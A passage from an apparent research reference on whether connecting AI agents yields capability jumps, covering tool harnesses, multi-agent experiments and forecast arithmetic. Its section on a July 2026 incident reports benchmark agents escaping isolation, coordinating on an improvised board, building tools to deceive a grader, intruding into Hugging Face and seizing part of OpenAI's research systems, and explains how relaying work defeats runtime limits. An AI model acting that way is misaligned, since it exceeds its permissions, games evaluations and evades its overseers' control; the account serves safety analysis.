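Adding software can also lower a score. With GPT-5.5, Rodionov's agents scored lower at both levels of effort when they had to maintain a simulator than when they only had to describe the rules. Maintaining a simulator takes time and tool calls, and an agent that plans with a wrong simulator can choose bad actions. Adding the checking software more than made up for this loss. The best combination therefore included the simulator even though it lowered scores on its own, which is another reason not to judge tools one at a time.

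In a contest for programs that play ARC-AGI-3, one of the three leading entries at the first milestone got its best score with all its extra components turned off (ARC Prize, 2026). Fox and colleagues found that extra note-writing tools added little once the agent had the log. Rodionov's earlier agent, with about 600 lines of instructions and two subagents, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5. The simple agent with a log scored 41.2% using about 30 lines of instructions and less than a fifth of the tokens.

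These comparisons change instructions, memory and software, so they don't isolate the effect of the number of tools. Kim and colleagues' evidence that teams do worse on tool-heavy tasks is also weak. Still, there is reason to expect extra tools to hurt performance, because their descriptions take up context. If each description takes 300 tokens and the harness loads 500 of them, they fill 150,000 tokens before the agent starts work. The agent also has more chances to choose the wrong tool. A harness can avoid much of this by loading only relevant descriptions, but then the agent depends on the search that selects them.

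### Converting a gain into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common scale for such gains. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training computation to get the same improvement. Let $f(C)$ be the score of a model trained with computation $C$. If a tool raises the score of a model trained with $C_0$ to $s$, then

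$$\text{compute-equivalent gain}=\frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C_0}.$$

If each doubling of training computation adds five points to a benchmark score, a tool that adds 15 points is worth three doublings, so its compute-equivalent gain is eight. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the methods they surveyed, including tools and better prompts, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The estimates are for models that are now several generations old.

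The measure works poorly when a tool supplies a missing step. No amount of extra training before the cut-off date would give a model yesterday's exchange rate, so the gain from a search tool on that task is infinite. On a benchmark where only a tenth of the questions need recent facts, the same tool might look like a modest improvement.

A gain can also be converted into months of progress, but on ARC-AGI-3 the result depends heavily on which period is used to measure the pace of progress. The adapted setup raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. In the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose by 55 points in the eight weeks from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, then by fewer than eight points in the eleven weeks to GPT-6.2. The 37-point gain therefore equals about five weeks of progress at the faster pace, or about a year at the slower one.

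Coding tools raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to close to 100% in July, and GPT-6 Astra came equally close without them in September, so on this benchmark the tools were worth about two months of model progress. But the two scores come from different sets of games, and the time between releases is a poor guide to how much extra training computation OpenAI used.

### What shared standards add

A protocol such as MCP greatly reduces the number of connections developers have to build between applications and tools. If 100 applications each need to reach 1,000 tools, developers would have to build 100,000 separate connections. With a common standard, they adapt each application and each tool once, for a total of 1,100 adaptations. Anything an agent can do with a tool through the protocol, it could also do through a custom-built connection.

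When someone publishes a new tool, every application that follows the standard could use it that day. If the tool supplies a step that agents were missing, many of them could make the same capability jump at nearly the same time. An agent could also combine the tool with others in ways their developers had never considered.

MCP and A2A are already used widely enough for such a gain to spread widely. But counts of downloads and supporting organisations don't measure whether agents complete more tasks. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents ten, then a hundred, then a thousand tools through one protocol, and counting the tasks they finish at equal cost. A sharp rise in finished tasks at some number of tools would be evidence of a threshold across the network. The ARC-AGI-3 experiments can't provide this evidence because they mostly tested single agents with a few general-purpose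 tools.

Those experiments do show that a common interface can limit a model's performance. ARC Prize's standard setup treats all companies' models alike, so it leaves out features that depend on one company's software. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize and OpenAI disagreed partly over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked the necessary features. If a widely used standard has a similar limitation, an update that preserves more of an agent's memory could improve many connected agents at once, without changing their weights or tools.

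## Observation of working systems and of one accidental connection

Companies now run agent teams on much longer jobs than those in the controlled experiments. One team has written a working compiler, but builders rarely give a single agent the same job and budget, so it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from connecting the agents. The strongest observational evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working alone found a way to communicate. Outside investigators judged that the agents achieved things together that single agents of similar ability probably could not, although their test scores did not improve.

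### Anthropic's research system

Claude's Research feature answers questions by searching the web and the user's own documents. A lead agent plans the work, saves the plan outside its context, and starts several subagents, usually three to five. Each subagent investigates one part of the question in its own context and returns a short summary. The lead agent then starts more subagents or writes the answer.

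Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team led by Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test in 2025. This is a relative gain, so if the maximum score was 100%, the single agent scored at most 53%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

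The comparison does not include a single agent with the same token budget as the team. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help to spend enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

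A single agent might not have been able to make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context held only 200,000. Subagents get around this limit by reading in separate contexts. But Moonshot later achieved most of its swarm's gain on BrowseComp with a single agent that could clear its context whenever it filled up, and Anthropic might have achieved much of its gain the same way.

The team's speed is easier to credit to its structure, because running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of early versions, in which agents started 50 subagents for simple questions and distracted one another with updates. Anthropic also warned that teams were poorly suited to tasks with many dependencies, such as most programming.

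### A compiler written by 16 agents

Eight months later, Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, used a team of agents for a large programming project anyway. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites.

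However, the compiler produced programs that ran slowly, and it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner called it "a competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*.

The agents were linked through a shared store of code, with no coordinator and no messages between them. To claim a task, an agent added a text file named after the task, and if two agents claimed the same one, the software accepted only the first claim. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes into the shared version and deleted its claim file. A new session then began with an empty context, and the agent read the project's notes to find out what to do next.

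Carlini doesn't report a run in which a single agent had the same $20,000 budget. Every session started with an empty context, so one agent could in principle have gone through the same 2,000 sessions in sequence. If the work divided perfectly, that would have taken 32 weeks instead of two. The project therefore shows that a team can save a lot of time, but not that it can build something a single agent couldn't.

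The clearest jump came from better models. Carlini had given the same project to earlier versions of Claude. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

A second sudden improvement came from changing how the work was divided. The agents had progressed smoothly while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 agents was no help.

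Carlini then redesigned the test to compile most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed to run, the fault had to be in that selection, and further rounds could narrow it down. Different agents could now look for different bugs in different files, and the team began making progress again.

This is a real example of the sudden gain that Tomašev and colleagues suggested could come from dividing work better. Nobody had changed the model or added agents. However, a person invented the new division, and the new test would also have helped a single agent, because it showed where each bug was.

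### The AI Village

The AI Village is a much less specialised example of an agent team. The nonprofit Sage started it in April 2025 as a public experiment in which agents running on different companies' models each have a computer and share a group chat. The first group was asked to raise money for charity and collected roughly $2,000 in about a month. The agents were later asked to write a story and present it to an audience, and they drew around two dozen people to a park in San Francisco.

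These are modest results for several agents working over weeks. In the first months, members of the public could also advise the agents in the chat, and some donors may have given because the experiment was novel. Nobody gave a single agent the same goal, time and audience, so the Village shows what connected agents did in an open-ended setting but not what the group chat added.

### Comparisons within one company

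Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes the kind of comparison that these cases lack. It describes 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, and could search wherever they liked. In the control, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

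| | Team with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Anthropic judges the team and the independent agents about equally efficient when it counts only flaws in the core directories. The team appears three times as efficient when all flaws are counted, but roughly half of those it found lay outside the core directories, and the independent agents had instructions to search only inside them. The team's main advantage was therefore its freedom to choose where to look, which a developer could also give to agents working alone.

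The team found flaws at a roughly constant rate, although its agents built tools and specialised as they worked. If sharing tools had produced a capability jump, the rate should have risen at some point. But the two groups found mostly different flaws, with only 12 in common, so using both methods would find more flaws than using either alone.

Agents looking for flaws can work independently of each other. Anthropic also asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game together in 12 hours, a task that requires code from different agents to fit together. All the games were bad. As teams grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the shared version, and this share fell most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

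Opus 4.6 agents did well on the compiler, where they had a team of 16, a good set of tests and a way to claim tasks. In the game project, a team of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 proposed changes and completed few of them. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Agents can use automatic tests to check whether a compiler works, but they have no similar way to check whether a game is fun.

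Newer models avoided most of these failures, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and completed most of its changes. A developer who gave up on an 80-agent team with an older model might therefore find that the same setup works with a newer one.

The models differed most on hidden-profile tasks, where groups have to pool their members' private facts. Groups of four agents running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, while groups running on the other Claude models did so in 17% to 36%. Each model was tested on 400 cases, so chance can't explain this gap.

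When one agent had all the facts, every model scored close to 100%. Single-agent tests would therefore have shown almost no difference between the models, while groups built from them differed by about 50 points or more. This is good evidence that a new model can make an existing link between agents much more useful without single-agent tests revealing it. But the groups still did no better than one agent with all the facts, so on tasks like these the jump would matter only where no single agent can have all the facts.

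### The accidental connection of July 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, to measure what its models could do. In each task, an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got past this isolation by finding weaknesses in a software service they all used.

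Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part, presumably because they had more time to look around after they got stuck.

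Late on 8 July, one stuck agent left a message asking for ideas, and other agents found it. The most detailed account of what followed comes from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted how quickly this improvised message board grew:

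| Time since the first message | Agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| 5 days | about 1,200 | over 70,000 (including files) |

The board's growth slowed during the first night, from 53 new agents in the first three hours to 23 in the next three. Much of the later growth came after OpenAI, unaware of the board, started new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. The group's computing budget therefore rose at the same time as its connections.

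The board worked as a hub, so the network did not need a critical density of links. Agents had used an earlier board in the same service until OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the messages. Agents were communicating again within about a day of the tests restarting, so the network did not depend on one lucky discovery.

On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark graded its tasks. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one agent confirmed that an approach worked, and by the afternoon over 90% were.

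### Dividing the work and passing it on

The agents had no assigned roles, but they quickly developed a structure. Some looked for information, others tested ideas or built tools, and a few mostly coordinated. One agent with an unusually large budget wrote in its reasoning that too many others were duplicating work. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

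The coordinator had itself inherited its project from the agent that started the board. It introduced itself to that agent about ten hours after the first message. The two had the same task, but the coordinator had far more budget left. The older agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the coordinator's reasoning shows that it skipped an inspection the older agent had already done.

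Handing on work in this way weakens a common safeguard, which is to limit how long each agent can run. If each new agent can continue where the last one stopped, enough agents in succession can pursue a plan for much longer than any one of them could.

The agents also improved how they communicated. On the evening of 9 July, one created a personal mailbox so that replies to it would not get lost among thousands of entries, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent seems to have had the same idea independently. Eight hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within minutes an agent looked at it and copied the idea. By 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some were signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

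This is cumulative learning of the kind Henrich described, but it happened over hours instead of generations. An agent that arrived on 13 July could use the conventions and tools accumulated over five days by reading the board.

### Conflicts and a shared mistake

Coordination often broke down. Agents could ask others to hold off using a shared resource, name an owner for it, or veto a plan, and many followed these rules. But one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. Others overwrote files that someone had asked them to leave alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes a complaint that one agent's constant updates were blocking another group's work and that the agent had ignored requests to pause.

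The agents also pooled reports of unexplained restarts of their virtual machines. They first suspected a shortage of memory, then dropped this idea when other agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. But one agent saw a regular pattern in very little data and told a whole team to prepare for the next restart, which didn't come when predicted. Pooling observations helped the group correct mistakes, but it also let an overconfident guess waste many agents' time.

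The agents' most consequential mistake was about the grader. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the following days trying to get around this check, and the Hugging Face intrusion grew out of that effort.

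OpenAI had never implemented the check, so, as Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting their flags. A single agent could have made the same mistake, since the belief came from a published paper. But on the board, hundreds of other agents started from one agent's reading of the paper, including new arrivals who adopted it along with everything else there.

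Pooling affected what agents were willing to do as well as what they knew. Many recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. One gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it thought a step was unauthorised, then went ahead when a third agent told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, and one agent asked the group for permission to email a stranger and accepted another's veto.

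### What the connection added

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached. Their most convincing example is observing what happens after an answer is submitted, which a single agent can never do because it stops running when it submits. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets submitted their work in a way that sent information about the grading back to those still running. At least one learned part of the command that started the grader.

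A lone agent could not have done this with any amount of extra computation. As in the example of agents that each hold one necessary fact, the gain is superadditive because the group could get and then use information that no member could both get and use alone. But the gain depended on a rule of this test. In other settings, a single agent can often try something, see the result and try again.

Other milestones are harder to judge. At least a dozen agents contributed to one tool meant to deceive the grader, and nearly a hundred others reproduced it. Several experiments risked ending an agent's run, so a lone agent would have had only one chance, while the group could lose a member and learn from the failure. This advantage also exists without live communication if someone keeps records of failed attempts and gives them to the next agent.

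The intrusion may have depended less on pooling than its size suggests. In the reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, one agent made the first two main advances and another made the third. Hundreds of others then reproduced and extended these steps. A single agent with a very large budget could perhaps have completed the chain more slowly. But the agent that made the first advance was following up a request from another, so it might never have started without the board.

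The clearest evidence against calling this a capability jump is that the group had not found a general way past the check it imagined by 13 July, when the investigation's data end. OpenAI says that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". Its technical report nonetheless says that the group completed its objectives. The group did break into Hugging Face, but it did not achieve what the break-in was for.

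The score is a poor measure of what the group could do, though. Agents that already had the flags kept working because of a false belief, and a group that is bad at passing a test can still be dangerous to a company whose systems it enters. OpenAI says that pooling work and computation amplified the agents' capabilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved.

The second problem is the new batches of agents. Activity peaked on 11 July, just after they arrived, and fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment for unknown reasons. The arrival and the stoppage each changed the number of agents, the total computation and the number of connections together, so the rise and fall in activity can't show which of the three mattered.

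The third is that there is no fair comparison group. Tens of thousands of agents started the benchmark and about 1,200 joined the board, but the rest are not a fair control because those that joined tended to have harder tasks and larger budgets. A fair test would give the same model the same tasks and total computation with and without a board. It would also have to run for days, since several of the group's projects took that long.

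In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for most of the reading. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

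The agents remained active until OpenAI intervened on 19 July, but OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events up to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports. The group may have reached further milestones in the last six days, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation and monitoring of such tests.

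The case is strong evidence that connected agents can obtain information and sustain projects that are out of reach for any one of them, but weak evidence about the size of the gain. It also shows that a test of separate agents can become a test of a group without the testers noticing, and the scores then no longer measure what a single agent can do.

### Why the agents looked for each other

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams. On some training tasks, an agent can start subagents and exchange messages with them through an official tool, and collaborating helps it succeed. OpenAI believes the habit of collaborating generalised, so agents without the tool began to look for other ways to communicate.

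Records from training support this explanation. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not access left a note asking others to upload it, and a day later more agents were finding and writing such notes. The notes often began as an agent's reminders to itself, or as a test of whether it could save a file. When another agent came across one, it sometimes inferred that it was not alone. In one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

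The agents' generosity also fits a history of shared rewards, which would make agents more likely to help each other by default. They shared findings that didn't help with their own tasks, and few seemed to take from the board without contributing. By contrast, Jha and colleagues found that small models rewarded only for their own answers learned to wait for others to send information first.

But team training may not be the whole explanation. Some agents that used improvised channels during training succeeded at their tasks, and OpenAI says that training then reinforced this behaviour directly. Impossible tasks and large budgets also gave the agents a reason to try every available option, including asking for help. To separate these causes, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with team tasks and one without, and compare how often each starts leaving notes when it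 gets stuck.

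## Forecasts and what connection does to them

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a trend measured on single models. The best-known trend comes from METR. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a connection that let models complete tasks ten times as long would equal about a year of progress. People who expect a large gain disagree about which type of connection would produce it. Others expect coordination overhead and better single models to erase most of the gain.

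### One model that learns every job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the boldest version of the case to Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025).

If a model could learn on the job as well as a person can, its developer could place copies in every occupation, let each copy learn one job, and combine what they learned. The combined model could do every job in the economy. People can't pool their learning this way because they can't merge their minds. Patel argued that such a model "functionally becomes superintelligent" even if AI never improves its own software. He then asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment.

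Sutskever answered that it is "likely that we will have rapid economic growth", but that its speed is hard to know. He said very efficient workers would push growth up, but the world is large and different parts move at different speeds. He expected countries with friendlier rules to grow faster. His reply doesn't settle whether pooled learning would amount to superintelligence.

Patel later argued that the first company with such a learner could have a different copy learn each job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that companies would specialise instead. Once one firm had spent heavily on mastering litigation, for example, its rivals would have little reason to learn it from scratch. This is a prediction about markets, so it doesn't rule out that one company could pool everything its copies learned.

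The argument also depends on continual learning, the ability to keep improving after training ends, and Patel considered its absence a huge bottleneck. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes Patel's comparison with a saxophone class in which each student makes one attempt and the teacher then writes notes on what went wrong for the next student. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes became. If Patel is right, shared memory stores are a poor substitute for learning. Mowshowitz replies that a model can consult millions of tokens of notes, write programs for the hard parts, and retry from the same starting point any number of times. The coding agents that rewrote their harnesses from pooled records support Mowshowitz's view, at least for work that a computer can check.

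Forecasts of when models will learn on the job vary widely. Patel gave even odds that it would happen by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds that it would happen by the end of 2028. Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

The forecasts also differ on whether the gains from pooling experience would arrive suddenly. In *AI 2027*, a developer trains its model further on real work experience every week, then every day, until better methods replace this improvised one. Pooling would then produce many small gains. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compared the lack of continual learning to limitations that hold until someone discovers "a magic trick". Such a discovery could produce a jump, and so could a developer that collected experience for a year and released the result all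 at once.

Even then, the gain Patel describes would mostly be in breadth. A model that had learned law, accounting and plumbing design from its copies might be no better at programming, so a test of long software tasks could miss the change entirely.

### A patchwork of lesser agents

Tomašev and colleagues describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of limited agents that can together do any task people routinely do, because each task goes to the agent with the right skill or tool.

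Their argument is mainly economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper specialized models. A harness designed for one field also tends to make an agent better in that field and worse in others. Both spread complementary skills across many agents, and standards such as MCP and A2A let the agents find one another.

How fast the network grows then depends on how much work it takes to install agents. Firms had to reorganise to make good use of electricity and computers, which held measured productivity down for years before it rose. If standards remove most of that work, Tomašev and colleagues expect "hyper-adoption", in which the network becomes complex faster than developers can build safeguards. A jump could therefore come from a rush of new connections as well as from a better orchestrator. An automated process might install the orchestrator, or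 agents might buy skills from each other without one. People could fill the remaining gaps by doing narrow tasks for the network, such as physical work.

There might be no clear moment when such a system arrives, and people might not recognise it at once. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks, across many fields, that no member can solve alone. They also suggest tracking the hardest tasks the best groups complete and looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

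The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2026) likewise writes in *AI Colonies Are Coming* that the frontier of AI lies in what a colony of models can do together.

The economic argument is more convincing as a reason why networks will exist than as a reason why they should outperform the best single model. A business that hires ten cheap specialists may get the same work for less. The hypothesis also depends on single agents having large gaps in their skills, and those gaps are shrinking. When Tomašev and colleagues wrote, most models could not complete three-hour software tasks. Kinniment and colleagues report that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A network's advantage is more durable where its members have data or permissions that their owners won't give to one agent.

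### Why the gain may be small or brief

Sutskever is sceptical about both copies and a single model that does every job. Patel mentioned forecasts in which a million copies of Sutskever on a server invent superintelligence, and asked how much the copies would add. Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research benefits from people who think differently. He thinks models from different companies are alike because they first learn from the same data, and differences only begin to appear in later training. Competition might add more differences, since an agent that sees others trying one approach has a reason to try another.

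A second problem is that merged models in the experiments tended to get worse as more specialists were added, and Patel's scenario involves thousands. A developer could instead collect the copies' records and train one model on all of them, as in *AI 2027*. This would avoid averaging weights, but the developer would have to do a training run and persuade customers to hand over the records.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that an inability to learn on the job is what holds agents back on most useful tasks. In a 2025 reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt says that agents fall short in software mostly because they are bad at acting as agents or get confused. If so, pooling job experience would not fix their main weakness. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the inability to learn on the job may limit them more now.

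The recent history of AI also gives some reason to expect no jump. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonable arguments that models might complete eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but progress "didn't involve any very large jumps". The doubling time for the length of tasks models could complete fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. Epoch AI also found that several measures of capability began to rise faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024. These large changes in method sped up progress without causing a jump. Connecting AI systems could still cause one, because a new link can reach thousands of agents in a day, while improvements from training reach users in releases months apart.

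Better single models may also catch up with connected ones. If connection lets models do tasks four times as long, an unconnected model should match them about seven months later. But users can connect the new model too, so the advantage disappears only if connection helps that model less. Kim and colleagues found that connection helped less on benchmarks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. In Anthropic's hidden-profile tests, however, the company's newest model gained far more from working in groups than earlier ones did.

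### Converting a gain into months

METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months and connection multiplies it by $G$, the gain is worth

$$d\,\log_2 G \text{ months}.$$

With a doubling time $d$ of 3.6 months, a fourfold gain is two doublings, or 7.2 months. This figure depends on which trend a forecaster uses. In January, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days for models since 2023.

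| Gain in task length | Doubling in 3.6 months | Doubling in 130.8 days | Doubling in 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 4.3 months | 6.5 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 8.6 months | 12.9 months |
| 10 times | 12.0 months | 14.3 months | 21.4 months |
| 100 times | 23.9 months | 28.5 months | 42.9 months |

Most experiments on connection report success rates instead of task lengths, so they need one more step. In the statistical model that METR (2026) describes, a model with horizon $h$ attempts a task of length $t$, and its odds of success are

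$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, $\beta$ is 0.86. Raising the success rate from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds by 2.25, and so multiplies the horizon by $2.25^{1/0.86}$, or about 2.6. At the current pace that is worth 4.9 months.

The example near the start of this reference used the same scores, 40% for one agent and 60% for ten connected agents. A single agent with the team's whole budget reached 58%, so extra computation accounts for 4.4 of the 4.9 months and connection for about two weeks.

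The same formula gives a rough value for some of the results in earlier sections, on the generous assumption that their tasks behave like METR's:

| Comparison | Success rates | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, single agent and best team (Kim and colleagues) | 34.9% to 63.1% | 7 months gained |
| PlanCraft, single agent and best team (Kim and colleagues) | 56.8% to 34.6% | 5.5 months lost |
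| BrowseComp, single agent that clears its history and Kimi's swarm | 74.9% to 78.4% | 1 month gained |
| All 25 ARC-AGI-3 games, five separate and five connected agents (Park and colleagues) | 2.2% to 8.0% | 8 months gained |

Some of the gain on Finance Agent and ARC-AGI-3 also comes from extra computation. All four values are under a year, but the formula gives no value for tasks that separate agents never complete, such as the puzzle game LP85, which had the most dramatic results.

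The estimate also depends on the slope. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was closer to a tenth of its 50% horizon, and with that slope, the rise from 40% to 60% is worth seven months instead of 4.9.

Equal multiples don't always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose with task length in a nearly regular way, so the problem mainly affects weak agents. There was little evidence for very long tasks, because METR had none longer than 30 hours in March 2026.

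Measurement error limits how small a gain from connection anyone could detect. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If a team's horizon and a single agent's each had an independent error of that size, the ratio between them would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7, or five months of growth at the trend rate. An apparent doubling from connection could then be noise, but a tenfold gain could not. Testing both on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty because some errors cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the team's horizon and the single agent's together. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

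### What counts as a jump on a fast trend

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, the research group AI Impacts searched history for sudden technological progress. It counts a discontinuity as moderate if one event brought 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and as large if the event brought at least 100 years. A discontinuity is robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend.

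If a jump has to equal ten years of progress at the earlier rate, no plausible effect of connection could count as one, however dangerous it was. On METR's current trend, ten years is 33 doublings, a gain of about ten billion times, which would take models from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of 135 million working years. Even on METR's slower long-run trend, the gain would have to be about 390,000-fold. The ten-year threshold is sensible for a technology that improves by 2% a year, because the gain required is then only 22%.

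A better threshold would exceed both measurement error and the usual irregularity between releases. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example of such irregularity. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. At the long-run pace, that increase would have taken eight months, so an ordinary release was more than five months ahead of the trend. Much of that lead could be measurement error, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

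A threshold of six months would therefore count some ordinary releases as jumps. A year of progress in one step, currently a tenfold gain, seems a reasonable minimum for a capability jump from connection. Forecasters should report the gain as a multiple as well as in months of progress. If the doubling time fell to two months, a tenfold gain would equal less than seven months of progress, even though the connected system's advantage over its parts would be the same.

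AI Impacts' base rates are still informative about technology in general. Of the 38 trends it investigated, 20 had a discontinuity of at least ten years and 15 had one of at least 100 years. The researchers looked for trends that might be discontinuous, so the rate for an ordinary technology must be lower. They traced the discontinuities to 63 events. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts ten of these as robust and large and five as robust and moderate. The other 48 departed less clearly from the earlier trend.

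According to AI Impacts' collection of historic trends, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, produced one of the largest discontinuities, with 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. This was a jump in reach rather than skill, because the cable supplied exactly what the trend measured but did not make anyone better at deciding what to write.

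### What the trend lines leave out

METR tests one model in one harness. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually runs each task six times independently, so no run can use what another has learned.

Some of these "single agents" are themselves small teams, however. METR (2026) describes a harness called Triframe, in which one subagent gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Another harness, ReAct, runs one instance in a simple loop. Early measurements suggested that GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Opus 4.5 with ReAct, so the internal team had no consistent advantage.

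METR also tested the companies' own coding tools. Claude Code can start subagents on its own, but Opus 4.5 did about as well with it as with ReAct. GPT-5 did no better with Codex than with Triframe. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. These results are evidence against an easy gain from subagents on METR's tasks, though the models are about a year old and later ones may coordinate better.

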